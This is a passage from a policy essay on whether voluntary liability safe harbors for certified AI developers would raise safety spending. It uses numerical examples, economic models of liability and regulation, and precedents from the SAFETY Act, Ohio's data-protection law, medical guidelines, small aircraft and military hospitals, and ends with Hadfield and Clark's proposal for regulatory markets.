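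For safety spending to rise, four things have to be true:

1. Developers fear liability enough to pay to avoid it.
2. Certification costs them less than the liability it removes.
3. The safety standard demands more than they would do anyway.
4. They do not become less careful once they are certified.

All four are hard to satisfy at once. A tougher standard is more likely to add to what developers already do, but it also costs more to meet, so fewer developers will accept it.

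### A developer's choice in numbers

Suppose an AI model could cause an accident that does $2 billion of harm. Its developer can spend $10, $30, $45 or $70 million on safety, which leaves a 4, 2, 1 or 0.5 percent chance of the accident, respectively. If the accident happens, the developer pays a fixed share of the harm, whether or not it was at fault, unless it is certified. This example assumes that certification gives complete immunity, and it ignores audit fees.

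The table shows expected costs in millions of dollars. The cost to society is safety spending plus all expected harm, and the developer's cost is safety spending plus its share of that harm.

| Safety spending | Expected harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost if it pays 40% | Developer's cost if it pays 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 90 | **42** | 82 |
| 30 | 40 | 70 | 46 | 66 |
| 45 | 20 | **65** | 53 | **63** |
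| 70 | 10 | 80 | 74 | 79 |

Society does best if the developer spends $45 million on safety. A developer that pays for 40 percent of the harm will spend only $10 million, because that brings its total expected cost down to $42 million.

Now a legislature offers this developer a safe harbor if it spends $30 million. The developer accepts, since $30 million is less than $42 million, and the chance of an accident falls by half. Potential victims gain slightly as a group, because their expected net loss falls from $48 million ($80 million of harm minus $32 million in compensation) to $40 million of uncompensated harm. But if the accident happens anyway, its victims receive nothing instead of $800 million.

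If the legislature asks for $45 million instead, the developer refuses, because its current expected cost is only $42 million. It keeps spending $10 million.

A developer that pays for 90 percent of the harm it causes already spends $45 million on safety, and its total expected cost, including damages, is $63 million. It will accept the safe harbor, which requires only $30 million in safety spending, because that saves it $33 million. It will then cut its safety spending by a third. The chance of an accident doubles, and the victims' expected net loss rises from $2 million to $40 million.

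In general, a voluntary safe harbor cannot raise a developer's safety spending by more than the liability the developer would otherwise expect to pay. Let *x* be the developer's spending without a safe harbor, *p* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *H* the harm from an accident and *s* the share of that harm the developer pays. The developer will accept a required level of spending *k* only if *k* is no more than *x* + *spH*, so the extra spending, *k* − *x*, cannot exceed *spH*. In the example, that limit is $32 million for the developer that pays 40 percent of the harm and $18 million for the one that pays 90 percent.

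The other lesson is that the effect of a safe harbor depends on how well liability works without it. The $30 million standard can have four different results:

- A developer that pays less than 25 percent of the harm refuses it.
- A developer that pays between 25 and 50 percent accepts and raises its spending from $10 million to $30 million.
- A developer that pays between 50 and 75 percent already spends $30 million, so it gets immunity for nothing.
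- A developer that pays more than 75 percent accepts and cuts its spending from $45 million to $30 million.

A $45 million standard would never reduce spending in this example, but a developer would refuse it unless it expected to pay at least 44 percent of the harm. To choose well between the standards, a legislature would need to know roughly what share developers pay. The $30 million safe harbor would also appeal most to the developer whose spending on safety it would reduce. It saves a developer that expects to pay 90 percent of the harm $33 million, compared with $12 million for one that expects to pay 40 percent.

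### How much liability developers have to fear

There has been too little litigation to tell what share of the harm frontier developers pay for. Economist Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) gives two general reasons to expect a low share: victims may not sue, and the person responsible may be unable to pay in full. In the paper's account, liability therefore gives people too little reason to be careful.

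Shavell's working paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives a formula for how much someone facing liability spends on care. The person chooses the amount, *x*, that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*), where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* the chance of a lawsuit after an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the person's assets. Harm beyond the person's assets therefore has no effect on the decision. For example, a developer worth $100 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than an equally likely $100 billion one.

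Both problems are serious for AI. A fraud victim may never learn that the thief used a model, and the worst accidents could bankrupt any developer. But the largest developers could pay for most ordinary accidents, and people do sue when they know which product was involved, as the chatbot suits show.

The share therefore varies with the kind of harm, which is awkward for Ball's proposal because it covers misuse, where victims have the most trouble tracing the harm and courts are often reluctant to blame the developer. If these are the claims developers have least reason to fear, developers will not do much extra safety work for protection from them.

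Ball's best reply is that companies fear unpredictable verdicts more than the average cost suggests. A developer might pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin, as people do when they insure their houses. In the example, the developer that pays 40 percent would accept the $45 million standard if certainty were worth another $3 million to it. This is plausible, and it would widen the range of standards that developers accept. But Ball supports it mainly with the insurance panic of the 1980s, which shows that uncertain liability can frighten businesses but doesn't show how much AI developers would pay to avoid it.

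OpenAI's support for Illinois SB 3444 is more direct evidence that at least one developer values protection. But the bill required little of developers beyond publishing a protocol and a report, so OpenAI's support does not show whether it would accept a standard that cost it tens of millions of dollars or delayed a release.

### What certification removes and what it adds

The example assumed complete immunity, which no state has given certified developers. If certification left the developer liable for 40 percent of the harm, it would spend $30 million and still expect to pay $16 million for accidents. It would refuse certification at that total of $46 million, and would accept only if certification reduced its share of the harm below 30 percent.

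The presumption in the May 2025 version of SB 813 probably would not have raised spending on safety, because a plaintiff could overcome it so easily. The evidence clause in the enacted law offers even weaker protection. Companies may seek audits to impress customers, but they have little reason to seek them for the legal protection.

A safe harbor with a narrow scope has a similar effect. A developer has to meet the whole standard to become certified, even if the safe harbor covers only misuse, or only claims under one state's law. If misuse makes up half of the 40 percent developer's liability, a safe harbor for misuse reduces the developer's share to 20 percent, and the developer would accept the $30 million standard, at a total cost of $38 million. If misuse makes up only a fifth of its liability, the developer would refuse.

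Certification can delay a release as well as cost money. Weil (2024) points out in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that making a system safe may require a developer to postpone its release substantially. A company racing its competitors may mind the delay far more than the auditor's bill.

A standard's effect depends on what developers already do. The March 2025 version of SB 813 required verifiers to certify that developers exercised "heightened care", which suggests more than ordinary caution, but it let each verifier define the phrase. The leading developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish safety frameworks. If a verifier's standard required only these practices, those developers would gain immunity for work they had already planned. The standard might still improve safety at a company with weaker practices, if that company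 expected enough liability to want the protection.

A single standard also fits poorly when developers pose different risks. In Shavell's model, a regulator who cannot tell which companies are most dangerous sets the standard that suits a company of average risk. The safer companies then spend too much and the more dangerous ones spend too little. Ball hopes that several verifiers would develop standards for different parts of the industry, such as open-weight models or startups that build agents. That could help, unless developers choose the most lenient verifier.

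### Combining regulation with liability

Economists have studied a closely related question for decades, which is whether safety regulation should replace liability or work alongside it. Shavell concluded that using both is generally best, and a numerical example in his working paper shows why.

In the example, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on who causes them. The regulator cannot tell who is more dangerous, so it must set the same standard for everyone. If there were no liability, the best standard would require each person to spend $86.12 on care. Adding liability changes the best standard:

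| Assets of each person | Chance of a lawsuit after an accident | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 |

In the first case, people who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm spend only the $70 minimum, and everyone else spends more because they could be sued. The regulator can set a lower standard because liability makes the more dangerous people exceed it. In the last case, liability is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so the standard alone determines how much people spend.

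Developers that join a safe harbor with full immunity are subject to regulation alone. In Shavell's basic model, regulation alone does as well as regulation combined with liability only when lawsuits are very unlikely or defendants have little money. A voluntary safe harbor fails under those same conditions, because developers with little to fear from lawsuits will not pay for protection from them. A legislature that believes liability is too weak to control AI risks therefore has good reason to regulate developers rather than rely on them to volunteer.

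Compulsory regulation avoids this problem. If a legislature required the 40 percent developer to spend $45 million on safety and left its liability in place, the developer's expected cost would rise to $53 million. The developer would not have agreed to this voluntarily, but the cost to society would be the lowest possible, and victims could still recover 40 percent of their losses.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better, namely who knows more about the risk, whether defendants can pay for the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, the first factor favors liability because developers know their own models best. The second and third favor regulation because a catastrophe may cause more harm than a developer can pay for, and victims of untraceable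 fraud don't know whom to sue. Running costs could favor either system, since lawsuits are expensive but happen only after someone is hurt, while a verifier has to audit every certified developer every year.

A verifier may know more than the developers it examines. For example, it could notice that the same trick defeats several companies' safeguards. Shavell extends his model to a danger that only the regulator knows about, and finds that the best standard rises when the danger is greater than companies think. This is a good argument for outside examination of AI models, but it does not require immunity, because liability stays in place throughout his analysis of using regulation and liability together.

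### Uncertainty about what courts will demand

Developers cannot predict what a court will call reasonable care. This problem worries Ball most, but Shavell's model leaves it out. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) centers its model on this uncertainty.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, in its working-paper version (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987), describes a company that chooses a level of precaution, *x*, to minimize *C*(*x*) + *R*(*x*)*A*(*x*). *C*(*x*) is the cost of the precaution, *A*(*x*) is the expected loss from accidents, and *R*(*x*) is the chance that a court will find the precaution inadequate, in which case the company pays for all of the harm. Otherwise it pays nothing.

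Extra precaution saves the company money by making accidents less costly and by making a court less likely to find the company negligent. If the company knows almost exactly what courts require, a little extra precaution greatly reduces its chance of losing in court, so it adds a safety margin and spends more than is best for society. If it has very little idea what courts require, extra precaution hardly changes its chance of losing, and it spends too little. Kolstad and his co-authors give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and AI is now in much the same position.

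Ball fears that unpredictable courts will hold AI development back, but great uncertainty can also make companies careless, because even a careless company may win in court. A minimum standard then makes companies take more care, because they know that no court will accept less. If uncertain liability is already making companies too cautious, however, a minimum standard makes them even more cautious. Ball's argument for limiting liability is strongest in that case, but he would need evidence that AI developers are too cautious.

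Kolstad and his co-authors also conclude that if liability stays in place, the regulator should generally set the minimum standard below the best level of precaution, because fear of liability will lead companies to raise their precautions to that level. Without liability, the regulator has to set the standard at the best level. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found, in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, that the argument needed one mild additional premise, which they supplied.

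Most regulatory standards are minimums, written on the assumption that people can still sue. If a legislature grants immunity to every developer that meets such a standard, it removes the legal pressure to exceed it. A verifier would then need a standard that set the right level of safety without the threat of lawsuits, which is much harder to write for a technology that changes every few months.

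*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to combine liability with a safety standard. It considers accidents in which potential victims can affect their own exposure to the danger. Because compensation is only partial when a victim dies or is seriously injured, negligence liability alone does not produce the right amount of care, and the best policy may be to use both.

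### When the standard becomes a ceiling

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff made a less mathematical version of this argument, objecting that the March 2025 bill would set a maximum for safety. They feared that developers would take a "check-the-box" approach once certified, and added that no certification process can identify in advance every risk of a complex system operating in an open-ended environment.

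Suppose the developer in the example has spent $30 million and received its certificate. It then finds a new safeguard that costs $5 million and would reduce the chance of an accident from 2 to 1 percent, preventing $20 million of expected harm. If the developer still had to pay for 40 percent of the harm, the safeguard would save it $8 million, so it would buy the safeguard. With immunity, the developer would save nothing by spending the $5 million.

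The legislature could try partial protection instead. The developer will buy the new safeguard only if it still pays for more than 25 percent of the harm, and it will seek certification only if it pays for less than 30 percent. Setting the developer's share within that narrow range would lead it to do both.

Weil had made a related criticism of SB 1047 in 2024, while it was before the California legislature. He objected that the bill would make developers liable only if they failed to take precautions listed in the statute. Nobody knows how to make frontier models reliably safe, so in his view a company could adopt every federal standard and industry best practice and still release a dangerous system. He wanted developers to ask what would make their models safe, instead of "what boxes they have to check" to satisfy the state. It would also be extremely hard to prove a safety plan inadequate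 if nobody had yet thought of a better one.

Weil's remedy was strict liability, which would give developers a reason to invent precautions that no legislator or judge had thought of. A safe harbor takes away that reason if it covers harm from dangers the standard overlooked. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned the expert group advising California that safe harbors would greatly reduce AI companies' incentives to take measures "not expressly required". They also thought it would be historically unusual to grant such protection in return for light requirements such as transparency and outside verification.

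The ceiling would not be completely fixed. Under Ball's plan, verifiers can update their standards, and they audit developers every year. Developers remain liable for gross negligence and for accidents in their own tests, and this liability may also lead them to fix flaws that criminals could exploit. A developer might also buy the $5 million safeguard to protect its reputation.

A verifier can require a better safeguard only after someone discovers it, and the developer's own engineers are the most likely people to do so. Under a safe harbor, the developer has a reason not to tell the verifier, because the next version of the standard may then require every certified developer to buy the safeguard. If the developer could still be held liable, it would have its own reason to want the safeguard.

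### Why insurance does not fill the gap

Compulsory insurance, which Weil favors, might seem to add pressure, since insurers would charge careless developers more. He has argued that it would also give a more cautious party a say in whether to release a dangerous model, because the developer would first have to persuade an insurer to cover it.

Weil and Arnold point out that insurance premiums encourage safety only if the developer is liable. A company that owes nothing for an accident has no reason to insure against it. If the law makes it buy a policy anyway, the price won't reflect the risk of an accident.

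Immunity removes the pressure that insurance premiums put on the developer to spend on safety. In the example, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a policy that pays 90 percent of the harm should cost $36 million if the developer spends $30 million on safety, and $18 million if it spends $45 million. The extra $15 million of safety spending saves $18 million in premiums. With immunity, the fair price of the policy is zero at every level of spending, so the insurer no longer acts as a second check on the developer and only the verifier remains.

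### Does tort law discourage research into risks?

Ramakrishnan raises a problem with liability that the numerical example leaves out. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage frontier developers from investigating the new and poorly understood risks of their models and from telling anyone what they find. This troubles him because society depends heavily on these developers to discover those risks.

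Each test can help a developer prevent an accident, but it can also produce the evidence that causes the developer to lose a lawsuit. The pension fund's best evidence, for example, was an engineer's warning that would not have existed if nobody had tested the fraud filter.

Immunity from lawsuits removes much of a developer's reason to test its models, because the developer no longer pays for the accidents that testing would help prevent. Immunity also lets the developer test without worrying that a plaintiff will use the results. That favors a safe harbor, but less strongly if the safe harbor has an exception for recklessness, as it should, because the developer can then still lose its protection if managers ignored a warning from the tests.

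Ramakrishnan does not think courts or legislatures can adequately solve the problem by changing the liability rules. He calls urgently for regulation that works before anyone is hurt and gives government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts the power to ensure that developers properly investigate and reduce their risks.

Ramakrishnan's argument therefore supports mandatory oversight over a voluntary scheme. A developer that suspects its model has a serious flaw can avoid close examination by declining voluntary certification, whereas a mandatory examiner can insist on the test. Parts of the March 2025 version of SB 813 would have served his purpose. Each verifier's plan had to explain how developers would disclose the risks and incidents they discovered, and how the verifier would enforce whistleblower protections. A legislature could require all of this without limiting anyone's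 right to sue.

Even under mandatory oversight, the required tests would still produce evidence for plaintiffs, so developers might run them halfheartedly or write vague reports. A legislature could respond with a much narrower protection that kept the results of required tests out of court but left the victim's claim intact. The pension fund might then lose the evidence that proved its case.

Ramakrishnan's proposal for malfunctions would make that loss easier to accept. It would let a victim's case go to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless if the model's behavior closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect. A developer would then gain much less by avoiding tests, because the victim could reach the jury without the developer's internal records. The rule would do little for the pension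 fund, though, if the model had simply followed the gang's instructions.

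## What earlier liability safe harbors achieved

No certified AI developer has relied on a safe harbor in court, so the evidence on their effects comes from other industries. Three American precedents resemble the AI proposals because they protect defendants who meet a safety condition: a federal law for anti-terrorism products, state laws on cybersecurity, and proposals to protect doctors who follow medical guidelines. Almost no one has measured how any of them affected safety. Economists have run much better studies of small aircraft and military hospitals, but there the law removed liability without requiring anything in return.

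### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies (SAFETY) Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the program. The program is meant to ensure that the threat of liability does not deter companies from developing and selling technology that could save lives, according to DHS's *The Office of SAFETY Act Implementation*. A company that sells bomb detectors, for example, could face ruinous lawsuits if a detector missed a bomb.

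The act has two levels of protection. The lower one is designation, in which DHS accepts a product or service as a qualified anti-terrorism technology. Designation caps the seller's liability after a terrorist attack at the amount of liability insurance that DHS requires the seller to carry. It also protects the companies that help make and distribute the product, but customers stay liable for their own negligence, according to PSPA's *Safety Act Designation*.

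The higher level is certification, which requires DHS to find that a designated product will perform as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use (CustomsMobile, *Safety Act Block Designation/Certification*, 2009). A court must then presume that the seller has the government contractor defense, which judges created for companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. That defense defeats the victim's claim completely. The victim can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the seller's application to DHS. Because no evidence about the product's flaws can overcome it, the presumption comes close to immunity. It is much stronger than the one in SB 813, which a single email about a bad safeguard might have overcome.

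Companies have used the program steadily. FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009) reported that DHS approved 67 products and services in 2007 and 65 in 2008, bringing the total since 2004 to 240. By the program's fifteenth year the total had passed 1,000, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site that called the number a testament to the program's success. But approval counts don't show whether any product became safer or whether companies would have sold the same products anyway, and they are harder to interpret without the number of applications DHS rejected.

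Companies' steady use of the DHS program is still the best available evidence that certification can cost them less than the liability it removes. Security firms have good reason to want the protection, because one terrorist attack could produce claims far larger than a firm is worth. Frontier developers also fear very large losses, but DHS reviews products whose whole purpose is to reduce danger, which their sellers would have tried to make work anyway. An AI developer would have to pay for precautions against its own product, and might have to repeat certification with every major update. DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists an airport guard service whose approval ran from March 2020 to April 2025, far longer than a frontier model stays unchanged.

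### The Las Vegas lawsuits

The act's protection became a public issue after October 1, 2017, when a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel fired into an outdoor concert in Las Vegas. He killed 58 people and injured more than 850, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020). More than 4,400 people brought claims against the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts. The company moved suits from state to federal court by citing the SAFETY Act, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation* by its lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson.

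In July 2018 MGM sued the victims, not for money but to have federal courts declare that it owed them nothing. MGM argued that its main security contractor, Contemporary Services Corporation, had DHS approval under the act (Pashkoff, 2018, *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*).

This argument had two obvious problems. The act mainly protects sellers, and MGM had bought the security service rather than sold it. The act also applies only to terrorism. The FBI had not called the shooting terrorism because the gunman had no clear motive, according to Fortune's *MGM Sues Las Vegas Shooting Victims* (2018). A company cannot use the protection until the Secretary of Homeland Security acts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MGM’s lawsuit against Las Vegas shooting victims, explained*.

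No court decided either question. In 2020 a judge approved an $800 million settlement, about $180,000 per claimant, with no admission of liability. MGM paid $49 million and its insurers paid $751 million. Nobody knows what the claims would have settled for without the act, so the case cannot show whether the protection saved MGM money. According to a commentary on JD Supra, there was no other known litigation in which a defendant had relied on SAFETY Act certification. Courts had therefore gone well over a decade without ruling on what the act's strongest defense covers.

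AI safe harbors could produce similar disputes. Ball's optional threshold and Illinois SB 3444 both depend on how someone classifies a disaster, and after a real one, hundreds of millions of dollars would depend on that classification. Businesses that deploy a certified model would also try to use the developer's certificate as a defense, as MGM did with its contractor's, and the March 2025 version of SB 813 would have let them.

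### Ohio's cybersecurity defense

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, addresses a harm much like AI misuse, in that a criminal does the damage and the victims blame a company for weak safeguards. The act gives a business an affirmative defense to certain tort suits over data breaches if it implements and maintains a cybersecurity program that meets recognized industry standards (Jones Day, *Ohio Adopts Safe Harbor for Businesses*, 2018). It is voluntary, setting no minimum standard and imposing no liability on businesses that ignore it (Burgess, *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, 2018).

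To use Ohio's safe harbor, a company must prove in court that its cybersecurity program met all of the law's requirements, according to Blank Rome's *Ohio’s Data Protection Act*. Nobody has to certify the program in advance. If hackers stole a clinic's patient records, the clinic could not just produce a certificate, as a developer could have done under the March 2025 version of SB 813. This makes the defense harder to abuse but also unlikely to end a case early.

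Utah and Iowa followed Ohio with similar defenses. Connecticut and Texas protect a qualifying business only from punitive damages, and Texas limits this protection to smaller businesses.

*Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis from Cleveland State University's law school, predicted that the Ohio law would improve cybersecurity. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* argued that it would instead lower security standards and leave victims of breaches without compensation. No study appears to have tested either prediction against security spending or the number of breaches. Such a study would be hard to do well because a company that operates nationally will rarely improve its security in Ohio alone, and a company with better security may detect and report more breaches.

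It is unclear whether the Ohio law led companies to do more than they would have done anyway. A business that already followed a recognized framework got the defense without changing anything, and there is no data on how many others changed their behavior to qualify. An AI safe harbor would be even harder to evaluate because there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas a researcher could compare Ohio's many thousands of businesses with those in neighboring states. If one developer hired more safety staff after a law passed, the reason might be the law, a new chief executive, or a recent accident.

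### Guidelines for doctors

A medical safe harbor would protect doctors from malpractice suits if they followed an approved guideline, such as a rule about when to order a scan. The Center for American Progress's *Reducing the Cost of Defensive Medicine* (2013) argued that this would give doctors a new reason to follow the evidence. It cited a finding that when some states stopped judging doctors by local custom, the differences in medical practice between those states and the rest of the country shrank by 30 to 50 percent. This suggests that professionals change their behavior when the law changes the standard it holds them to.

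Legislatures have given researchers little chance to test the safe harbor itself. A review for MedPAC (2010), which advises Congress on Medicare, listed safe harbors based on clinical guidelines among the less tested malpractice reforms. Katz (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, still found no such laws in place to learn from.

The best evidence comes from Oregon, where the federal government funded research into safe harbors while a state task force looked for ways to reform malpractice law. In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 malpractice claims that insurers had closed between 2002 and 2009. They concluded that legal protection for doctors who followed designated guidelines would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1 percent of the claims.

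A likely explanation is that a safe harbor changes the result only when a doctor followed the guideline and would otherwise have had to pay. Doctors who follow good guidelines already tend to win, and those who ignore them would not qualify. The Consumer Attorneys of California made the same point about SB 813, saying that courts already give credit for meeting a meaningful standard.

The study's title is more optimistic than its result supports. The study applied a safe harbor rule to old claims, so it had to assume that doctors would have treated their patients the same way. It therefore measured how much the protection was worth to doctors, not whether it would make them more careful. Its claim about patient safety depends on whether safe harbors can persuade more doctors to follow guidelines. The paper also lists practical obstacles, including choosing the guidelines and keeping them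 up to date.

For the investment claim, the Oregon result suggests that developers might pay very little for a safe harbor, because it would rarely change how a case ended. Doctors' actual risk of being sued for malpractice is also low. According to the Oregon Medical Liability Task Force (2010), studies of hospital records in other states found that 97.5 to 98 percent of patients injured by medical negligence never filed a claim. But Katz notes that doctors overestimate their legal risk. This supports Ball's view that people will pay more to avoid lawsuits than the average cost would justify, though a frontier developer has a legal department to correct such mistakes.

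AI developers might gain more from a safe harbor than doctors would. Courts defer to customary practice in medicine but not in engineering, so a certificate with real legal force could change the outcome of many more cases in AI than the Oregon study found in medicine.

American malpractice law has since moved toward a milder rule. Under the American Law Institute's new Restatement of medical malpractice law, following an authoritative guideline may be enough for a jury to find that a doctor was careful, but it is not conclusive. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2025) gives an example. A doctor tells a low-risk patient that she needs a mammogram only every two years, as a federally created task force recommends. Twenty months after her last one, she is found to have advanced breast cancer. If she sues and her expert favors yearly tests, the doctor can get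 the case to a jury with the guideline alone, though the jury may still decide against him.

Hall stresses that this is not a safe harbor. It gives guidelines about as much weight as SB 813 now gives audits, and it also lets a good guideline stand in for an expert witness. But in one case he discusses, a court refused to trust guidelines because the organizations that wrote them had moved into "litigation policy to serve their members' own interests". An AI company that cited a standard written by its own industry would have to expect the same accusation.

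### Small aircraft after 1994

The aircraft and hospital studies cover laws with no safety condition. They can show whether people take less care when they no longer have to fear lawsuits, but not whether certification makes them take more. A required standard, which those laws lacked, can also limit how far safety spending falls. In the earlier example, the developer that expected to pay for 90 percent of the harm cut its safety spending from $45 million to the $30 million that the safe harbor required. It would have cut its spending to $10 million if a legislature had simply abolished its liability.

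American makers of small planes sold about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. They blamed the decline on lawsuits, many over planes built decades before. That year Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended makers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cutoff as a natural experiment, since a plane's design does not change when it reaches that age but its owner can no longer sue the maker. They drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from federal records of more than 210,000 from 1982 to 2003. Because accidents are rare, they took half of the sample from planes that had been in one, then reweighted the results to match the true proportion of 13 percent. They adjusted for each plane's age, model, year of manufacture and use.

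| Comparison | Estimated change in the chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over 18, before and after the 1994 law | Fell 11.2% |
| Planes that turned 18 between 1995 and 2003 | Fell 11.6% |
| Planes aged 19 compared with planes aged 17 | Fell about 15%, not statistically significant |
| Planes over 18, before and after an imaginary law in 1987 | Rose slightly, not statistically significant |

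Accidents fell when liability ended, from about 7.4 to 6.6 a year for every 1,000 planes. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012), the published version, estimated a somewhat larger fall of about 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

This happened because owners and pilots became more careful once they could no longer expect compensation from the maker. They retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night. Accidents that investigators blamed only on the weather give a fairer picture of ordinary pilots' habits. In those accidents, more pilots had worn seat belts, filed flight plans and had their planes inspected within the past year.

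The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. When Helland and Tabarrok separated minor accidents from serious ones, they found a decline only in minor accidents, which made up 12 percent of the total, and none in serious ones. They nonetheless estimate that the law would have prevented 58 deaths, by assuming that fatal accidents fell along with the rest. That assumption is hard to reconcile with this result.

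Engineers had designed the planes in this study at least 18 years before liability ended, so ending it could not change how carefully they were designed. The study is therefore not evidence that manufacturers stay careful without liability. A company designing a new plane after 1994 still faced 18 years of possible lawsuits. AI developers, by contrast, keep changing their models and safeguards after release, so a loss of liability could immediately affect how careful they are.

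The study does show that potential victims may protect themselves better if nobody will pay for their injuries. A business that deploys an AI agent might likewise check the agent's work more carefully if it could not sue the developer. The finding applies poorly to strangers. The pension fund in the earlier example could confirm large transfers by phone, but it had no say in which model the gang used or how well its filter worked. Pilots, by contrast, chose their own planes, and their associations lobbied hard for the 1994 law because they wanted manufacturers to stay in business.

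The aircraft industry also gives Ball's side another argument, that liability can make a product more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that makers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. Pilots kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some customers also switched to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Lawsuits could make AI more dangerous too if they stopped developers from replacing flawed models with safer ones. But developers now replace their models within months, and a new model can be more dangerous than the old one because it is more capable.

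### Military hospitals

The study of military medicine is a better test of what defendants do. For many years, active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue anyone for malpractice if military doctors treated them on a base. Retirees and the spouses and children of active-duty members could sue over treatment in the same hospital. All of these patients, including active-duty members, could sue over treatment in a civilian hospital.

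Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups. Because military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides liability, the economists measured the gap between them for active-duty patients and subtracted the same gap for patients who could sue in both places. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which sent active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they gained the right to sue. The data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper.

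Both methods produced similar estimates. Hospitals spent about 5 percent less on inpatients who could not sue, and gave them 22 percent fewer diagnostic tests. The researchers found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or to return to the hospital, but did not consider this conclusive. They also warned that military doctors are more likely to be on salary than other doctors, and that active-duty patients are unusually healthy.

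*Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) shows why the second comparison group was needed. It found notably better outcomes for childbirth patients treated off base, with slightly more intensive care. It compared two kinds of hospital rather than two liability rules, so it does not contradict the earlier study. But if the earlier study's adjustment missed some of the differences between hospitals, its estimates would be inaccurate.

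This is good evidence that professionals respond to the threat of lawsuits, and the investment claim depends on developers responding too. It is also evidence that professionals do less when the threat disappears, as critics of AI safe harbors fear developers would. That is bad only if the extra work was useful, and much of the testing these hospitals dropped seems to have done little for patients. An AI developer that tested its models 22 percent less after certification might likewise drop tests that served only to impress a jury, or it might drop the ones that would have found the flaw in the fraud filter.

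In a passage that Healthcare Dive quotes, Frakes and Gruber concluded from their results that a guideline safe harbor could save money, just as immunity did, if the guideline required only as much treatment as patients would get if they could not sue. If it required what most doctors do now, spending could rise or fall. Doctors who had been doing more than the guideline required might cut back, while those who had been doing less might add treatment that their patients did not need. The $30 million standard in the earlier example similarly raised one developer's spending and cut another's. In AI safety, however, extra precautions by the less careful developers could be a benefit.

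The hospital researchers could check for harm because deaths and readmissions are common enough to count. With AI, the harm that matters most may be a disaster that happens once or never. If a certified developer cut its safety spending and the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident rose from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of ten years without an accident would fall only from 90 to 82 percent. Researchers could therefore learn very little from a decade without a disaster about whether the safe harbor had made the developer less careful.

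## Whether private certifiers would stay strict

If accidents are too rare to show whether certified developers are careful, a state has to trust the verifiers. Ball borrowed the idea of competing verifiers from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In other industries, competition for clients has tended to make certifiers lenient. But one large experiment suggests that changing who chooses, pays and checks certifiers can correct much of this leniency.

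### How a regulatory market should work

Hadfield and Clark think government agencies lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules and keep them up to date. They also think that leaving the details to industry standards bodies lets private companies decide questions that voters should control, such as what counts as unfair discrimination. In the regulatory market they propose, the government decides which outcomes it wants, and licensed private regulators find ways to achieve them.

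One of their examples concerns the risk that terrorists will use a frontier model to make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
2. It appoints an expert group and gives it a general goal, such as high confidence that even the best known attacks on a model won't give terrorists extra help with dangerous toxins.
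3. Testing companies show the group their methods, and it licenses those that meet the goal.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed company and pays it, and can switch to another one later.
5. The group keeps evaluating the testing companies, and can suspend or revoke a license.

Hadfield and Clark expect this to bring more expertise, because engineers who know AI well could start or join testing companies backed by private investors. They also expect it to be faster, because a company that profits from better tests has a reason to keep up with the technology. It would also allow experiments. In another example, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of ordinary people, much like juries. Each country licenses the regulators whose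 methods it trusts.

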